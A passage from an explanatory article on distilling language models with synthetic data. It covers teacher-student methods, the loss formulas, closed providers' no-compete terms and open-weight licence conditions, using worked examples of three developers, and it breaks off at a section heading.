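# Open-weight and closed AI models as sources of synthetic training data: licences, cost, quality and the limits of distillation

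## How one model produces training data for another

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. During training, software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. Developers then train the model further on example questions and answers to turn it into a useful assistant. People used to write nearly all of these examples, but models now write a large part of them.

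Synthetic data is training data that a model, rather than a person, has written, rewritten or graded. That model is called the teacher, and the model trained on the data is called the student. Distillation means training a student to reproduce what a teacher does.

According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), models before the generation of OpenAI's GPT-4 made too many mistakes to write or judge training data reliably. Synthetic datasets have grown quickly. Alpaca, which Stanford researchers released in 2023, has 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for training models to reason, has on the order of 10 billion tokens. Lambert reports that people still have to write the test questions and establish the correct answers, and that the leading laboratories treat human judgements of which answer is better as a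 competitive advantage.

### What a teacher does

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, sort most ways of generating data into three types, in which the teacher model answers prompts, invents new problems or improves existing examples. The teacher can also act as a grader, which needs separate treatment because the student may never see any text the teacher wrote.

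The simplest method is answering, in which the teacher writes a response to each instruction on a long list the developer already has. Given "Explain to a ten-year-old why the Moon seems to change shape", the teacher writes a paragraph, and the student is trained on it. The developer controls which topics the data covers, but the teacher's responses set the standard for a good answer.

A developer with few questions can have the teacher invent more, usually by showing it some worked examples, drawn at random from a small seed set, and asking for another of the same kind. After a seed problem about the length of a train journey, the teacher might write, "A tap fills a 60-litre tank in 12 minutes. How many litres flow each minute?", with the solution, 5. The developer repeats this until the set is large enough, and can use the new problems as examples too. Alpaca's training data came from a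 method of this type, Self-Instruct, with OpenAI's InstructGPT as the teacher. Because the same model writes both the question and the answer, a wrong solution enters the dataset unless somebody checks it. Most developers check, and the share of generated examples that pass is called the acceptance rate.

Improving starts from existing examples that are too easy or not detailed enough. For example, "Write a function that sorts a list" can become "Write a function that sorts a list of orders by date, newest first, and puts orders without a date at the end". The Evol-Instruct method prompts the teacher to make problems more complex in this way. To test teachers on improving programming examples, Kim and colleagues took simple instructions paired with one to three lines of code from the question-and-answer site StackOverflow, and had each teacher refine them.

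*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) includes the prompt that Meta's Llama 3 was given to grade web pages for educational value. A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic and more points for relevance, clarity and suitability for school teaching, up to a total of five. The model justifies the total in at most 100 words and then states it. A clear page on photosynthesis might earn four points, and a garden centre's page about houseplants might earn one. A developer can then train a model on only the high-scoring pages.

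Running a large model over billions of pages is expensive, so developers often have it grade a sample and train a small student model to imitate the grades. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used this method on German text. Llama-3.3-70B scored 500,000 documents for coherence, information value and educational quality, and three small models were each trained to predict the scores for one of these qualities. The student also copies the grader's errors. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), people who applied the FineWeb criteria by hand scored pages 0.77 points lower on average than Llama 3.1 70B did. That gap probably overstates the error on ordinary pages, because the study used the pages whose scores from the small classifier changed most after a rewrite in the style of Wikipedia.

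A model can also grade answers by choosing between them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model reads a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that better fits the principle. Developers collect thousands of these choices into a preference dataset and use it to train a model to give the kind of answer that was chosen.

Real projects chain these jobs together. *The distillation panic*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gives the example of a developer who uses a GPT model to make a first batch of data, then trains a small specialised model on it to turn PDF files into clean text. The developer runs that model over a huge number of documents and trains a new model from scratch on the output. The essay leaves open whether the last model is distilled from GPT. The question is hard to answer partly because "distillation" has two meanings.

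### The two meanings of distillation

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes how to transfer the abilities of a large network to a small one that is cheaper to run. The small network learns to match all the probabilities the large one assigns, because even those for wrong answers carry information. For example, a trained classifier might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot, a comparison that is missing from the label "BMW" alone.

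A network produces its probabilities from raw scores:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for class $i$, $q_i$ is the resulting probability, the sum runs over all classes $j$, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so the small ones become large enough to affect training. Teacher and student use the same high temperature during training, and the student uses a temperature of 1 afterwards.

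On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a small one with ordinary training made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single parameter, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, although they tuned the correction on the test itself, which inflates the figure. The small network had learned about 3s from the large one's probabilities for other digits, some of which look a little like a 3.

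For language models the classes are tokens, and the network makes a new prediction at every position in a text. Kim and Rush (2016) worked out what this means for distillation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, a paper on machine translation. They wrote down two losses, a loss being the number that training tries to make small. The first carries over the 2015 idea:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k \in V} q(k \mid x, y_{<j})\,\log p_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<j})$$

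The symbols are:

- $x$ is the prompt, and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_J)$ is a text of $J$ tokens that follows it.
- $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before position $j$.
- $V$ is the vocabulary, the set of all tokens, and $k$ is one token in it.
- $q$ is the teacher's probability for token $k$ at that position.
- $p_\theta$ is the student's probability for the same token, and $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters.

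The loss is large wherever the teacher gives a token a high probability and the student gives it a low one. The text $y$ only supplies the context. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) points out that $y$ can come from a person or from the teacher.

The second loss needs nothing from the teacher except its writing:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{|\hat{y}|} \log p_\theta(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

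Here $\hat{y}$ is the text that the teacher wrote in reply to $x$, $|\hat{y}|$ is its length in tokens, and $\hat{y}_j$ is its $j$-th token. The loss no longer contains the teacher's probabilities $q$. It is the ordinary loss for training on any text, so anyone who has a teacher's output can train on it.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the teacher's text has "Canberra", the text loss at this position is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, and it falls to zero when the student gives Canberra a probability of 1. The probability loss is about 0.75, and it reaches its minimum of about 0.38 only when the student's three probabilities equal the teacher's, so the student also learns that Sydney is a more likely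 mistake than Melbourne. A developer could recover roughly the same information from text by sampling the teacher's answer a hundred times and training on every reply, including the ten or so that would be wrong.

Kim and Rush arrived at the second loss as an approximation. They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities over all possible complete texts, but could not compute this because the number of texts grows exponentially with length. They replaced the full distribution with the single text that scored highest in beam search, a procedure that extends several promising partial sentences at once. For German to English, that text held on average only 1.3 per cent of the teacher's probability. Students that trained on the teacher's text still beat students that matched its probabilities on English to German, and did about as well on Thai to English. Translation is a favourable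 case because the source sentence fixes most of what the answer can contain, while an open-ended request allows far more varied answers.

"Distillation" now mostly means training on a stronger model's output, with or without access to that model's token probabilities. The narrower sense, which requires those probabilities, is still used inside laboratories that own both models and in newer methods where the teacher scores the student's own attempts token by token.

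### What each kind of model shows a data maker

The loss a developer can use depends on how the owner releases the teacher model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. Developers can use it only through a service run by its owner or a reseller. The hidden procedure may include web search, output filters, more than one model, or instructions that the owner adds to every prompt. The text a developer collects is the product of this whole procedure, and any hidden instruction affects every example in the dataset.

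An open-weight model is one whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download and run, whatever the licence. The data maker chooses the instructions and how the model picks each token, and can see the probability of every possible token. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has offered all of these probabilities since the original GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, though some services return the probability of the text they produced. An open-weight model rented from a hosting company stays at a fixed version, but not every host provides the probabilities.

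A fully open-source model comes with what others need to rebuild it. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require developers to release all the training data, a concession that *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes as contested.

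| What the data maker gets | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None, or a few | All | All |
| Reasoning trace (the text a model writes before its final answer) | Usually hidden or summarised | Visible | Visible |
| Hidden instructions and filters | Likely | None, if self-hosted | None, if self-hosted |
| Version | The owner can change or withdraw it | Fixed once downloaded | Fixed once downloaded |
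| The teacher's own training data | Hidden | Usually hidden | Published, or described in detail |

People often call open-weight models "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about most publicly released models, citing Meta's Llama, which has a restrictive licence and no released training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Only a few models are fully open source, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2.

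On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a general index of ability, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that this put Kimi about three months behind. The gap varies by skill. In computer security, Barry measured a gap about twice as long in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

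### Three developers and their questions

Suppose a university group wants to publish a dataset of mathematics problems with worked solutions, along with a model trained on it. A teacher model will write both the problems and the solutions. Any flaw in the group's permission to use this data would also affect others who download the dataset or the trained model and build on them.

A second developer is a company that needs a classifier for its own use, such as one that sorts customer messages by urgency. The teacher model grades a sample of messages, and the company trains a small student model to predict the grades, much as in the German project. The data and the student both stay inside the company.

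The third is a company training a general assistant that it plans to sell. It wants a teacher model that can write good answers on almost any subject, and its product will compete with products from the firms that own the best closed models. Those firms' terms usually contain a no-compete clause, which forbids using the service or its outputs to build competing models or products.

All three have to answer the same questions. The order matters, because a "no" near the top can make the rest irrelevant.

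1. Do the closed provider's terms allow this use of its model's output?
2. Does the open-weight model's licence allow it, and did that model's own training data come from a closed one?
3. If the terms forbid the use, could the provider detect it and do anything about it?
4. How have companies and governments responded to large-scale unauthorised distillation, which is distillation from a closed model against its owner's terms or access rules, and could their measures reach a developer of this kind?
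5. Which of the available teachers produces the best student for the task?
6. Does the student need something that a closed model's text leaves out?
7. What will the dataset cost, counting the examples that fail the checks?
8. Could someone else regenerate the data later, or trace an error back to its source?
9. What will the student pick up from its teacher that nobody meant to teach it?

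## What closed providers' terms allow

Anyone who uses a closed model agrees to a contract with the company that runs it, including any no-compete clause. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one set of terms for individuals and another for businesses and developers. Anthropic's consumer terms cover its Free, Pro and Max plans. Its commercial terms cover its Team and Enterprise plans and its API, through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. OpenAI's business agreement covers its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Business, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

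A consumer account is a poor source of training data, whatever the student model is for. In OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users agree not to extract output automatically. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit bots and scripts unless the user has an API key or Anthropic explicitly permits them. A person could copy a few answers by hand, but collecting 50,000 requires a program, so a data maker will usually work under the business terms.

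### What the clauses forbid

OpenAI's current business agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. Its no-compete clause has the same wording as in the May 2025 agreement and in the version for US government customers, which the General Services Administration approved on 30 April 2026. Anthropic's restriction for business customers is in its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to 17 June 2025.

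| Contract | In force since | Forbidden use | Exceptions in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | 1 January 2026 | "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | None |
| OpenAI, business | 1 January 2026 | "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its products and services | Private classifiers, and fine-tuning inside OpenAI's service |
| Anthropic, consumer | 8 October 2025 | "To develop any products or services that compete with our Services", including to train models | None |
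| Anthropic, business | 17 June 2025 | "access the Services to build a competing product or service", including to train competing models | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |

OpenAI restricts what customers do with its models' output, while Anthropic restricts what customers use its service for. Suppose a start-up trains no models but uses Claude to write the code for a chat app that runs on another company's model. It may have broken Anthropic's clause, because the app is a competing product. If it had used an OpenAI model to write the same code, OpenAI's clause would not apply, because the app is not a model.

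The difference can also work in the customer's favour. A company might save two years of answers from a customer-support tool and then decide to train a general assistant on them. Under OpenAI's wording, it doesn't matter why the company first asked for the answers, because it is now using output to develop a competing model. Under Anthropic's commercial wording, the company could argue that it accessed the service to answer customers, not to build a rival, though I would be wary of building a business on that argument.

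Both companies' terms use verbs broader than "train". A teacher model's output includes the grades it gives, the test questions it writes to measure the student, and the code it writes for the training run. A developer who uses any of these to make a competing model is using output to develop it, even if the student is never trained on the teacher's prose. None of the four contracts exempts small amounts of output.

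Anthropic's consumer clause is the broadest of the four. Its examples of competing products include using the service "to develop or train any artificial intelligence" models. The commercial terms limit the same phrase with the word "competing", but the consumer terms do not. Because the phrase is given as an example of a competing product, it could cover training a model only if the result competes. It could also mean that Anthropic treats all model training as competition. Google's terms for its Gemini models are closer to OpenAI's because they target competing models rather than competing products in general.

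Buying access through another company may not avoid the restriction. Anthropic put the same clause in its 2024 terms for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. In its app terms, OpenAI also forbids developers who build apps for ChatGPT from using the requests their apps receive to develop competing models.

### OpenAI's exception for private classifiers

OpenAI's March 2023 terms banned using output to develop competing models, with no exception (OpenAI, 2023). An exception had been added by 14 November 2023, the date of OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023). The 2025 agreement moved it to the definitions at the end, under the name "Permitted Exception".

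The exception has two parts. The first lets a customer use output to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", provided the customer does not distribute them or make them commercially available to third parties. OpenAI's examples are classifiers and embeddings (models that turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can find similar texts). The second part lets a customer use output to fine-tune, or further train, models that OpenAI itself provides. The wording of the first part has barely changed since 2023. In the second, OpenAI has since added "customize" to "fine tune" and tied the permission to services on its pricing page.

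The condition about third parties covers free distribution as well as sales, so it rules out putting a classifier online for anyone to download. The exception matters only for models that would otherwise count as competing with OpenAI. The clause doesn't apply to other classifiers, so developers can publish them.

The exception is harder to apply to a classifier that filters training data. Suppose a company has a GPT model grade 500,000 web pages, trains a private classifier on the grades, and uses the classifier to pick the pages for training a new general assistant. The classifier fits the exception. The assistant competes with ChatGPT, but it is trained on ordinary web pages that the company's own classifier selected. The exception's wording doesn't make clear whether this is allowed. OpenAI could argue that its output indirectly helped to develop the assistant. The company could answer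 that OpenAI permitted the only step that used the GPT model's output.

### Owning the output

The restrictions on training can seem odd beside the ownership clauses, because a company can own a text and still not be free to train on it. In its business agreement, OpenAI states that the customer "owns all Output" and transfers to the customer any rights OpenAI has in it. OpenAI makes the same transfer to consumers.

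Ownership and the no-compete clause are separate promises. A customer can own a set of answers and print them in a book, but would still break its contract with OpenAI by using them to develop a competing model.

The ownership clauses also give customers less than they seem to. They apply "as between" the customer and the provider, so they don't settle whether a third party has a claim on the text. The providers transfer their rights "if any", so there may be none to transfer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which override the main agreement where the two conflict, exclude ChatGPT's spoken output from the rights that customers receive.

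In both its consumer and commercial terms, Anthropic transfers its rights in the output "subject to" the customer's compliance with the terms, a condition OpenAI does not attach. A customer who trains a competing model might therefore lose those rights as well as break the contract. The commercial terms are not entirely clear on this, because in them Anthropic also agrees, without that condition, that the customer owns its outputs. How much the condition matters depends on whether Anthropic had any rights in the text to transfer.

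### What a breach can cost

The quickest penalty is loss of access. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI can suspend a business customer who violates it, but must first make reasonable efforts to give notice. Anthropic can suspend a business customer when it "reasonably believes" the customer is breaking the no-compete clause, and accepts no liability for losses from the suspension. A suspension could cost a company whose own product runs on Claude far more than the dataset was worth. Consumers have even less protection, because Anthropic can end their access without notice if it believes they have breached the terms, and need not refund their subscriptions.

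US government customers get better terms. OpenAI can suspend their access only when the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, and disputes follow the procedures for federal contracts.

OpenAI may also keep content that violates its no-compete clause. It normally deletes a business customer's content within 30 days after the contract ends, but it can retain "Abusive Customer Content". This covers any input or output that violates its list of restrictions, which includes the no-compete clause.

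To claim money, a provider must usually go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. OpenAI and its business customers must first try to settle informally for 60 days, and Anthropic and its business customers for 45 days. Both companies can still ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop doing something. Anthropic's consumer terms send disputes to the courts in San Francisco. For injunctions, users also agree that breaking the rules on use, including the no-compete clause, causes irreparable harm, and they give up the right to demand that Anthropic prove actual damage.

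The limits on damages for business customers differ in a way that is easy to miss. OpenAI has two limits, each with its own exceptions:

- Neither side normally owes the other for indirect losses, such as lost profits. This protection disappears if the customer breaches the list of restrictions.
- Neither side owes more in total than the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A breach of the restrictions does not remove this cap, but gross negligence or wilful misconduct does.

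If a company spent $20,000 on OpenAI's API in the year before it broke the no-compete clause, and broke it through an honest mistake about what counts as competing, OpenAI could claim lost profits but could recover no more than $20,000. If the company knew that the clause applied and went ahead anyway, OpenAI could argue that this was wilful misconduct and that there is no cap.

Anthropic's written terms are more lenient. They exclude lost profits and cap damages at twelve months' fees, except where one side must cover the other against third-party claims. These limits apply only as far as the law permits, so a customer who breaks the clause on purpose can't be sure they will apply. Individuals have less protection than businesses, because the caps in both companies' consumer terms protect only the provider. Anthropic also requires these users to cover its losses from any breach.

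### After the contract ends

A customer could stop using the service, keep the generated text and train on it later. Whether the no-compete clause still applies depends on which terms survive the end of the contract. Under OpenAI's 2023 terms, provisions survived if they were by nature meant to. The May 2025 agreement replaced that general rule with a list of specific sections, which does not include the restrictions on use. The government version of April 2026 adds confidentiality to the list but still leaves out those restrictions.

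A former customer therefore has a reasonable argument that it may train on old OpenAI output. But ending the contract does not cancel liability for earlier breaches, and a company that began work on the competing model while it was still a customer may have committed one. A large customer may also have different terms, because updates to OpenAI's agreement do not generally change order forms that both sides have already signed.

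Anthropic also leaves its business restrictions off its list of terms that survive termination, but adds a catch-all for any provision that must survive "to fulfill its essential purpose". Anthropic could argue that this covers the no-compete clause, which would be pointless if a customer could escape it by closing an account. But the clause is about accessing the service, and a former customer could reply that it no longer does so.

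### Cut-offs and the lack of enforcement

The best-known case of a provider cutting off a customer is Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's access to Claude. WIRED reported in August 2025 that Anthropic did this because OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic called this a violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems is standard in the industry, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. The dispute was about more than training data, which fits the breadth of Anthropic's clause.

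Public cases like this are rare, and many developers treat the clauses as a formality. Developers have published Alpaca and many other datasets generated with OpenAI's models. But past tolerance gives developers little protection, because OpenAI and Anthropic both state that they can enforce a term later even if they have not done so before. These statements don't settle whether a court would uphold the clauses.

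### Ways to get permission

Anthropic's commercial clause has an exception for what Anthropic "expressly" approves. The current sentence mentions training competing models and reselling the service before it mentions approval, so it is a little unclear whether the exception covers both. The May 2024 version did not yet include the words about resale, and the exception plainly applied to training. This suggests that a customer can still ask for permission to train competing models.

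OpenAI's clause doesn't mention approval, but a customer with enough bargaining power could ask OpenAI to write a permission into the order form, which prevails over the main agreement if the two conflict.

The other route is to train a model inside the provider's own service. OpenAI's exception covers this directly. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer's use of its fine-tuning service does not violate "the prohibition on training" if the training is only for the customer's use of that service. It isn't certain which prohibition Anthropic means, since its commercial terms also forbid Anthropic from training on customers' content. With both providers, the student model stays on the provider's service, so this route doesn't help someone who wants to publish a model or run it independently.

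### The three developers

The company that sorts its own customer messages has the easiest case. If it uses OpenAI's API, its student model fits the exception because it is a classifier that stays inside the company. The company would need to check the terms again before selling the classifier to other firms. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, so the company's case depends on what "competing" means. It is hard to describe a tool that nobody else can buy as a competitor to Claude. Anthropic's best counter-argument is that the tool replaces work the company would otherwise pay to have Claude do, but by that reasoning almost any in-house software could count as competing.

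A company that plans to sell a general assistant would be competing with ChatGPT and Claude in any ordinary sense of the word, so it needs written permission from the provider or a different teacher model. Using the closed model only for grading wouldn't avoid the restriction, because grades are also output.

The university group's case is the hardest to decide. None of the four contracts has an exception for research or non-commercial work. OpenAI's exception doesn't apply, because the group's model writes solutions instead of sorting data and because the group wants to publish it. The case therefore depends on whether a free model that solves mathematics problems competes with a paid general assistant that also solves them. The group could argue that it sells nothing, but OpenAI could reply that some people would use the free model instead of its own. When Stanford released Alpaca, it restricted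 the model to academic research, citing OpenAI's ban on competing models as one reason.

Publishing the dataset does not by itself break OpenAI's clause, because a set of problems and solutions is not a model. Anthropic also forbids customers to support a third party's attempt to build a competitor by accessing its service. This probably does not cover ordinary publication, since someone who downloads a dataset does not access the service.

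OpenAI's business agreement does not define "compete", although it defines dozens of other terms. It also sets no date for judging whether two products compete, and OpenAI keeps entering new markets. By November 2026, OpenAI had separate terms for healthcare, financial services, website building and personal agents. A developer could train a model to answer questions about investments when OpenAI sold nothing similar, and be competing with OpenAI a year later.

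## What open-weight licences allow, and where the open model's own data came from

A developer who can't train on a closed model's text can download an open-weight model and have it write the data instead. How the developer may use that data depends on the model's licence.

| Model | Licence | Released or last changed | Terms on training with outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | August 2025 | None |
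| Gemma 4 (Google) | Apache 2.0 | 2 April 2026 | None |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | 14 August 2026 | None |
| DeepSeek V4 | MIT | 24 April 2026 | None in the licence, but DeepSeek's service terms allow distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | OpenMDW-1.1 | 4 June 2026 | Expressly unrestricted |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Kimi K3 License | 27 July 2026 | No ban, but conditions for larger businesses |
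| Llama 4 (Meta) | Llama 4 Community License | April 2025 | Allowed, if a released student's name begins with "Llama" |
| Earlier Gemma models (Google) | Gemma Terms of Use | 1 April 2026 | Allowed, but the student may carry Google's use restrictions |

### Licences without conditions on outputs

Apache 2.0 and MIT are software licences that predate today's language models. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), a Linux Foundation submission to the Open Source Initiative, says existing open-source licences generally do not address model outputs. Neither Apache 2.0 nor MIT has a clause against training competing models, so a developer can train any student model on the outputs.

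Someone could still argue that the student is a derivative work of its teacher, in which case the licence's conditions would apply. Those conditions are light. MIT requires anyone who distributes the work to keep the licence text and copyright notice, and Apache 2.0 adds rules about notice files and statements of changes.

OpenAI's customers may not use text from its paid service to develop a competing model, but they may use text from its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. NVIDIA (2026) lists gpt-oss-120b among its teacher models, with an Apache 2.0 licence.

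Models in the same family can have different licences. Gemma 4 was the first Gemma release under Apache 2.0. According to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), the change spares developers "prescriptive terms of service". Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 but added licensing limits to its Max model, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026).

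DeepSeek explicitly permits distillation, in addition to using a permissive licence. When it released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence, DeepSeek (2025) announced that "API outputs can now be used for fine-tuning & distillation". The current terms of its hosted service also allow paying customers to use outputs for distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid in theirs. Willison (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4* that the newer V4 model has the standard MIT licence.

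OpenMDW-1.1, a licence the Linux Foundation wrote for AI models, imposes no "restrictions or obligations" on the use, modification or sharing of outputs. A user who sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses the licence, unless the suit responds to one the other side filed first. Dolan reports that NVIDIA had adopted OpenMDW-1.1 for 19 models by August 2026. NVIDIA's licence for an earlier set of models banned the use of outputs to improve any other large language model (NVIDIA, 2023).

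### Kimi K3's conditions for businesses

The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page starts like the MIT licence and doesn't ban training on outputs. It then adds two conditions:

- A company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of the model if it sells access to language models in a way that gives customers meaningful control, such as through an API, and if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any twelve months.
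- A company must display "Kimi K3" in any commercial product that uses the model and has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

Suppose a company earns $25 million a year selling API access to its own assistant and wants to use Kimi K3 to generate 200,000 training examples for the assistant's next version. It would need Moonshot's agreement, even though its customers would never send requests to Kimi K3.

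The company might rely on the licence's exemption for internal use, which covers uses that don't make the model, its outputs or its "underlying capabilities" available to third parties. It could argue that its customers see only the new assistant's text. Moonshot could reply that distillation is meant to move the teacher's capabilities into the student, which the company then sells.

The display condition is no clearer. The Kimi K2 licence had a similar condition, and Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked whether it would apply to someone who used Kimi only to clean a dataset and then trained a different model on it. The condition applies when the model "is used for" a product, and Moonshot kept that wording in the K3 licence. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the K2 licence had only the display condition, so Moonshot's terms have become stricter.

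Neither condition applies to the university group from the earlier sections, because it doesn't run a model-hosting business or have a large commercial product. It would lose the internal-use exemption by publishing its dataset, but it doesn't need that exemption.

### Licences that follow the student

In its *Llama 2 Community License* (2023), Meta initially prohibited using the model's outputs "to improve any other large language model", apart from Llama 2 and its derivatives. Llama 3 kept a similar restriction. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes it as covering the training of any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise", which is broader than the Llama 2 licence's wording. The FineWeb project trained a small classifier on Llama 3's grades, which would have required permission on Meta's reading, though the phrase "large language model" leaves room to disagree.

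Meta replaced the ban with a naming rule when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. A developer who uses Llama's outputs to train or improve a model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with "Llama". *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) marks up the differences between the two licences. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same naming rule.

The rule does not affect a company that keeps its student model private. Under it, the university group would have to call its mathematics model something like "Llama Solver", even if the model had no Llama parameters. The group would not have to add the label "Built with Llama", which Meta reserves for products that contain a Llama model or build on one.

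An older Qwen licence has a milder version of this rule. Anyone who releases a model trained on Qwen's outputs must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the model's documentation, according to the text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licences. A model trained on text from both Llama 4 and a Qwen model under this licence would need both the Llama name and the Qwen notice.

Google's terms for Gemma models before Gemma 4 go further than a name. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) count a student as a "Model Derivative" if its developer transfers patterns from Gemma's outputs to make it "perform similarly to Gemma". The definition expressly includes training on synthetic data. A developer who publishes such a student must:

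- pass on Google's use restrictions as an enforceable part of the student's licence
- give every recipient a copy of Google's terms
- include a notice file with the model, unless people can use it only as a hosted service.

If the developer breaks the terms, Google can end the agreement, and the developer must then delete the student as well as Gemma.

The terms exclude outputs from the definition of a Model Derivative, and Google claims no rights in them. The university group could therefore publish a dataset generated with Gemma 3 without attaching these conditions to it. A model trained on that dataset to solve problems the way Gemma does might still be a Model Derivative. A classifier that only sorts messages by urgency probably isn't one, because it doesn't perform like Gemma in any general sense.

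### The hosting company's terms

Many developers can't run the largest open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, and Nemotron 3 Ultra needs at least eight of NVIDIA's recent data-centre chips. These developers usually pay a hosting company for access instead, so they have to accept that company's terms as well as the model's licence.

The licence on the Kimi K3 weights has no non-compete clause, but Databricks, a data and AI company that hosts Kimi models, forbids customers from using the models' output to "build, train, distill, develop, or improve" anything that competes with Kimi. The ban covers products and services as well as models, so it resembles Anthropic's clause more than OpenAI's. Databricks can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach.

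Moonshot may have influenced this clause, because large hosts need its agreement before they can offer Kimi K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* describes the $20 million threshold as low enough to cover almost every cloud platform that resells models. Moonshot's licence also waives its two business conditions for anyone who uses Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own products or a certified partner. A developer who goes through a partner could avoid those conditions but still face a no-compete clause in the partner's terms.

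Different hosts can attach different terms to identical weights. Willison reports that seven companies were already offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights. A data maker should save a copy of the host's terms on the day of generation, because the dataset won't show which host produced it. Data makers can also rent computers and run the downloaded weights themselves. The cloud company's general terms still apply, but terms that cover only the hosted model don't.

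### When the teacher had a teacher

An open licence can only cover rights that the company granting it holds. OpenMDW-1.1 makes users "solely responsible" for clearing anyone else's rights in the model, and the Kimi K3 licence offers no warranty that the model or its outputs are free of infringement. These disclaimers matter because an open-weight teacher may have been trained on a closed model's outputs. Moonshot, for example, has been accused of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable.

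The PDF example in Interconnects is a good test of how far a restriction on the use of a model's outputs extends. Suppose a developer has a GPT model transcribe 100,000 pages and trains a small document-reading model on the transcripts. That model converts 50 million documents into clean text, and someone trains a general assistant from scratch on that text.

1. **Training the reader.** The developer is OpenAI's customer and is using its output directly, so the no-compete clause applies if the reader competes with OpenAI's products. OpenAI could argue that it does, since GPT models also read PDFs. The exception for private classifiers probably doesn't help, because the reader transcribes documents instead of sorting them.
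2. **Converting the documents.** The clean text comes from the reader, not from OpenAI's service. Nearly all of its words come from the people who wrote the documents. OpenAI's best argument here would be about how the developer made the reader, not about the text.
3. **Training the assistant.** The assistant competes with ChatGPT. If the same developer trains it, OpenAI could argue that the developer used GPT output to develop it, with the reader as an intermediate step. If a stranger downloads the clean text and trains the assistant, that person may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms, and OpenAI would need some basis other than its contract with the first developer.

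The restriction therefore applies most clearly at the first step. After that, it binds the customer more easily than it binds other people who obtain the text. It doesn't depend on how much the last model learned from GPT. If the small model wrote mathematics solutions instead of transcribing pages, far more of GPT's knowledge could reach the assistant, but a stranger who downloaded the solutions still wouldn't be a party to the contract.

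The older Gemma terms are meant to cover the whole chain of distillation. They define "Output" to include text from a Model Derivative as well as from Gemma. If a student of Gemma 3 generates training data for another model that is supposed to perform like Gemma, Google could argue that its restrictions apply to that model too. Llama's naming rule mentions only the outputs of Meta's own materials, so Meta would find it harder to extend that rule past the first student.

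### The teachers behind Nemotron and OLMo

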